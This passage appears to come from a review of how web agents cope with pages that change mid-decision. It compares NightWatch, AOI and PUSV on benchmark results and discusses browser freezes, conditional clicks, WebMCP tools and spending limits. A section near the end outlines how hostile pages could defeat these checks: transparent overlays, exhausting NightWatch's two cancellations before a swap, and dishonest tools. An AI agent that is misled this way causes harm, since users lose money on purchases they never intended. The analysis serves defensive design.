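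| Time per task outside model calls | 197 seconds | 133 seconds |
| Total time per task | 666 seconds | 615 seconds |

The stale action figures count changes anywhere on the screen. The share of targeted actions whose target area had changed fell only from 1.2% to 0.8%, which probably explains why the agent completed about as many tasks as before. (The results varied by about 4 percentage points from run to run, so 66.3% and 68.0% are level.)

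On these mostly still screens, NightWatch helped mainly by choosing better when to take the next snapshot. It interrupted the model about once every two tasks and canceled an action about once every 33 tasks.

A fixed wait does badly because pages vary so much. In the plain agent's runs, the screen took a median of 1.2 seconds to settle and a mean of 2.1, but the slowest 1% of steps took 15.8 seconds or more. A fixed wait of W seconds wastes an average of at least

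W − mean settling time

per step. Waiting 15.8 seconds would cover 99% of steps and waste at least 13.7 seconds on each. NightWatch needs about 0.65 seconds at best to recognize that a page is ready: 0.05 for the next picture, 0.3 of stillness and 0.3 for the small model. If every page took equally long, a fixed wait would be the better choice.

The bill for the agent's model use stayed within 3% of the plain agent's, but running the small model adds the cost of a graphics processor. Speed matters more than size here, since a 27-billion-parameter watcher took 7.6 seconds per call and did worse on changing pages.

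To test NightWatch on changing pages, Su and colleagues used the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks that need no sound. Adding NightWatch raised the agent's success rate from 39.5% to 44.2% (from 58 to 65 of 147 runs). The standard deviation between runs was about as large as the gain, at 4.2 points without NightWatch and 5.1 with it. Both with and without NightWatch, the agent completed 26 of the 49 tasks at least once. With Qwen3.8-27B as the agent's model, the success rate was 34.7% in both cases.

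Su and colleagues also rebuilt the plain agent's two-second wait inside NightWatch's software, and that version completed only 33.3% of tasks. NightWatch leads this version by 11 points but the original by less than 5. Because the two versions of the same fixed wait differ by 6 points, the evidence that NightWatch completes more tasks is weak, though there is much better evidence that it avoids early snapshots and saves time.

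### What each intervention contributes

Su and colleagues then removed one intervention at a time on the changing pages. The last column gives the share of targeted actions whose target area had changed:

| Version | Tasks completed | Time per task | Target changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 44.2% | 113.4 seconds | 3.6% |
| Without wake | 38.1% | 122.7 seconds | 3.8% |
| Without interrupt | 30.6% | 133.1 seconds | 4.2% |
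| Without void | 36.1% | 132.6 seconds | 15.9% |

The version without wake took its next snapshot as soon as the screen stopped moving. In the full version, wake acted in 49% of steps, interrupt in 15% and void in 6%.

Removing void had the clearest effect, more than quadrupling the share of actions aimed at a changed target, even though void acts least often. Every removal also made tasks slower.

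The success rates are harder to interpret. With wake and void but not interrupt, the agent completed 30.6% of tasks, fewer than the original plain agent, which had none of the interventions. There is no obvious reason why wake and void would make an agent worse, and the drop from the rebuilt plain agent's 33.3% is small enough to be chance.

### Why AOI and PUSV did worse here

Two earlier systems had done well in their own developers' tests. AOI, with its extra images, speech text and notes, more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, and PUSV's screenshot comparison stopped every attack that used a window. On Su and colleagues' 49 changing-page tasks, neither beat the plain agent:

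| | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain agent | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| AOI | 37.4% | 34.0% |
| PUSV | 33.3% | 32.0% |
| NightWatch | 44.2% | 34.7% |

Su and colleagues were testing their own system against rivals, but the disagreement has more specific explanations.

With MiMo, AOI scores only three runs out of 147 below the plain agent, too small a difference to show that AOI does harm. But its original large gain has disappeared, partly because these tasks have no sound, and tasks with speech had supplied more than half of that gain. The lack of sound can't be the whole explanation, because in Li and Shi's test Claude also improved with AOI on the silent groups of tasks, which include games, from 25 to 37 out of 50.

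Su and colleagues also removed AOI's list of page elements, so every system worked from screenshots alone. This allowed a fair comparison of when each system looks at the page, but it took away a very useful part of AOI. Claude completed 16 of 100 tasks when Li and Shi gave it only the task and a screenshot, and 46 when they added the element list.

The new test also used different models, which matters because AOI's extra images had already helped Claude but harmed Gemini 3 Flash. AOI captured few extra images in the new test, about one for every three steps on the transient message tasks. The two studies are therefore compatible, since the complete AOI helped Claude a lot, while its images and notes alone did little for MiMo or Qwen.

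The studies also found opposite effects on cost. Richer snapshots save money only if the agent needs fewer of them. Li and Shi found that AOI halved the cost of running Claude, from $2.72 to $1.35 per 100 tasks, because the agent needed 4.8 steps per task instead of 10.7. Su and colleagues found that AOI raised MiMo's cost by 52% on OSWorld-Verified. Each model call grew from about 4,500 to 7,000 input tokens, which accounts for nearly all of the increase, so AOI can't have saved many calls.

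PUSV has a different problem in that it can cancel a good click when the page changes harmlessly. Xu set its limits on a quiet desktop, where harmless activity changed less than 0.05% of the pixels per second, and counted intercepted attacks. On a live dashboard, an ordinary refresh can exceed its 0.2% limit. After PUSV cancels the click, the model spends several more seconds deciding, and the dashboard may refresh again in that time.

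With MiMo, PUSV completed 14 of 27 dashboard runs and 6 of 30 transient message runs, while the plain agent completed 19 and 11. These samples are small, and PUSV's overall score equals that of the rebuilt plain agent. But PUSV did as well as the plain agent on the quieter OSWorld-Verified tasks, which fits the explanation.

NightWatch treats an advertisement differently from a dialog, so it avoids many of these false alarms. But like PUSV, it might miss a price change, because two new digits may alter less than 0.04% of the screen.

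### A short freeze and a click with conditions

All these systems leave a short delay between the last check and the click. Jiang and colleagues propose two browser features that would remove it.

The first way is to have the browser briefly freeze one part of the page, such as the line for seat F12, while the rest keeps working. Scripts couldn't move the button, change its text or put anything over it. The agent's software would freeze the line, check it, click the button, and then release the line.

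The freeze has to be short. If it lasted the 6.5 seconds a model might need, the page could still show seat F12 at $80 after the site's server had sold the seat or raised its price. A one-time password would also expire on schedule, even though its countdown on the page had stopped.

The other proposal is to attach conditions to a click. The agent would send something like "click this button if it is the same button, in the same place, and the price beside it is still $80". The browser would check the conditions and click in one indivisible step, or return an error so that the agent could look again. A change to an advertisement elsewhere on the page wouldn't block the click. But the model or its software has to choose the right conditions. If they left out the price, the click would still buy the ticket after the price had risen to $95.

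As of early December 2026, no browser seems to offer either feature to outside agents. The closest is the code for Chrome's own agent, which compares a click's target with the last snapshot. A copy of *page_tool.cc* from Chromium 139 already contains this comparison. Chromium's click code also refuses to click a disabled button. Both checks are built in, and an agent can't add its own, such as "only if the total is at most $90". The same part of the code has files for page, paint and network stability monitors, which suggests that Chrome also tries to wait until a page is ready.

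Jiang and colleagues also suggest having a model check after each action whether the result matches the plan. Each check requires another snapshot and model call, and the model's judgment can vary from run to run. A check would help an agent that opened the wrong article, but it would come too late to stop a payment that can't be undone.

### What WebMCP adds

WebMCP is a proposed way for a website to offer its functions, called tools, directly to agents. A travel site could offer a "book flight" tool, which the agent calls with a flight number instead of finding and clicking buttons.

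Google (2026) has been running a public trial of WebMCP since Chrome 149, and warns that the design may still change. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft that is not on the official track to become a web standard. Microsoft's *WebMCP* trial page lists an expiry date of 17 November 2026, so that trial has ended unless Microsoft extended it. The tools exist only on sites whose owners add them, and an agent has to visit a site to find out whether it has any.

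A tool call can't click the wrong button when the page shifts, but the model can still be relying on an old price when it makes the call. *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), Google's guide for developers, gives a sample booking tool that takes only a flight ID and a number of passengers. If the fare rises while the model is working, nothing in the call itself prevents a booking at the new fare.

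A site could fix this by adding a "maximum total" to the tool's inputs. Its server would then check the real total against the maximum and complete the booking in the same step only if the total didn't exceed it. On an honest site, this would be better than a click with conditions, because it would use the server's current price and include every fee. WebMCP lets developers define such an input, but the sample doesn't include one.

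The guide, as updated on 26 November 2026, doesn't describe a freeze or a click with conditions, but it does include a signal for pages that are not ready. From Chrome 160, a page can signal to agents that it is still registering its tools, and they wait for up to 10 seconds. This prevents an agent from reading the list of tools too early but doesn't cover ordinary content such as fares.

A site can also mark a tool as having serious or irreversible effects, so that the browser can require the user's approval. The mark is off unless the developer turns it on.

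### Approval and spending limits

Asking the user adds another delay, during which the page can change. Suppose a price changes at random, every ten minutes on average. The chance that it changes during a 6.5-second gap is about 1%. If the user takes a minute to reply and the agent then clicks without looking again, the chance rises to about 10%.

The delay does less harm if the user approves terms, such as "seat F12, for no more than $90 in total", instead of a click. The software can compare the current page with those terms after the user replies. A price increase from $80 to $85 wouldn't require asking the user again, but a different seat would.

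Developers are still working out how WebMCP should request user interaction. In June, the community group drafting WebMCP discussed replacing the current method, partly to support agents that run outside a browser, according to minutes published by W3C (2026), the web's main standards body.

A spending limit can work without information from the page. Some card issuers offer card numbers with a maximum charge, which an agent could set to the user's budget. For the buyer with $90, the issuer would refuse the charge if the agent clicked seat A3 at $140 by mistake, or if the price of F12 rose to $95 before payment. It would also refuse F12 at the original $80, because the hidden $18 booking fee brings the total to $98.

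The limit has to cover the whole task, or the agent could make two purchases of $80 each. It also applies only to the amount, so a wrong seat at $70 would go through, and so would the right seat with a blocked view. Some legitimate purchases would fail, because hotels often reserve more on a card than they finally charge. None of the agent studies described here tested such a limit, so they don't show how often it would block legitimate purchases.

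### Pages that work against the agent

Several of these remedies depend on the site's owner being honest. A dishonest shop can change what a button does while keeping its text and position the same, so a click with conditions would still go through. It can also leave the displayed price unchanged and charge a different one. Because the shop writes its own WebMCP tools, it can ignore the maximum total and omit the mark that would trigger a request for approval.

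Su and colleagues didn't test NightWatch against attackers. It works from pictures, so a transparent layer over a button would probably get past it. NightWatch also cancels at most two actions per step, so that a page that keeps changing can't block the agent forever. An attacker could use up both cancellations with obvious changes, then make the real swap on the third click.

Jiang and colleagues' check makes a last-moment swap hard to time, even on a hostile page, but it can't help if the page was misleading from the start. Asking the user doesn't help either if the request repeats a false total from the page. A spending limit enforced by the bank still holds, because the shop doesn't control it.

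### When the page is faster than the model

Starting again gives the model a newer snapshot but no more time. The agent never completed 21 of the changing-page tasks. On those tasks, the model needed 9.1 seconds per step, and 53 of the 63 runs with NightWatch ended at the time limit.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this becomes hopeless. Suppose the model needs L seconds, and changes that matter come at random, every T seconds on average. If the software restarts the model at each change, the average time until it finishes a decision without interruption is

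T × (e^(L/T) − 1)

| A change that matters comes every | Model needs 9.1 seconds | Model needs 2 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 10.6 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 14.8 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 59 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| 1 second | 2.5 hours | 6.4 seconds |

NightWatch allows only two interruptions per step, so it wouldn't keep trying for 2.5 hours. After the second, the model finishes its decision using a snapshot that may already be out of date.

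The table also shows why a faster model helps so much. Li and Shi found some evidence for this with xAI's Grok-4, which took 80 to 180 seconds per call. It completed 25 of 100 tasks with AOI, while a faster version completed 47. Li and Shi attribute the difference to speed, although the two versions may differ in other ways. Gaining speed by thinking less can hurt performance, as Realtime-Bench showed with a model that responded in under a second but failed most live tasks.

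Some software avoids the wait by preparing rules in advance, as AAPT does, or by updating a click's position without calling the model, as Chronotope does. Both methods work only when the kind of change is known beforehand. For other changes, the page has to be made easier to use. Jiang and colleagues ask site owners to keep buttons in place and advertisements away from them, which would also help people.
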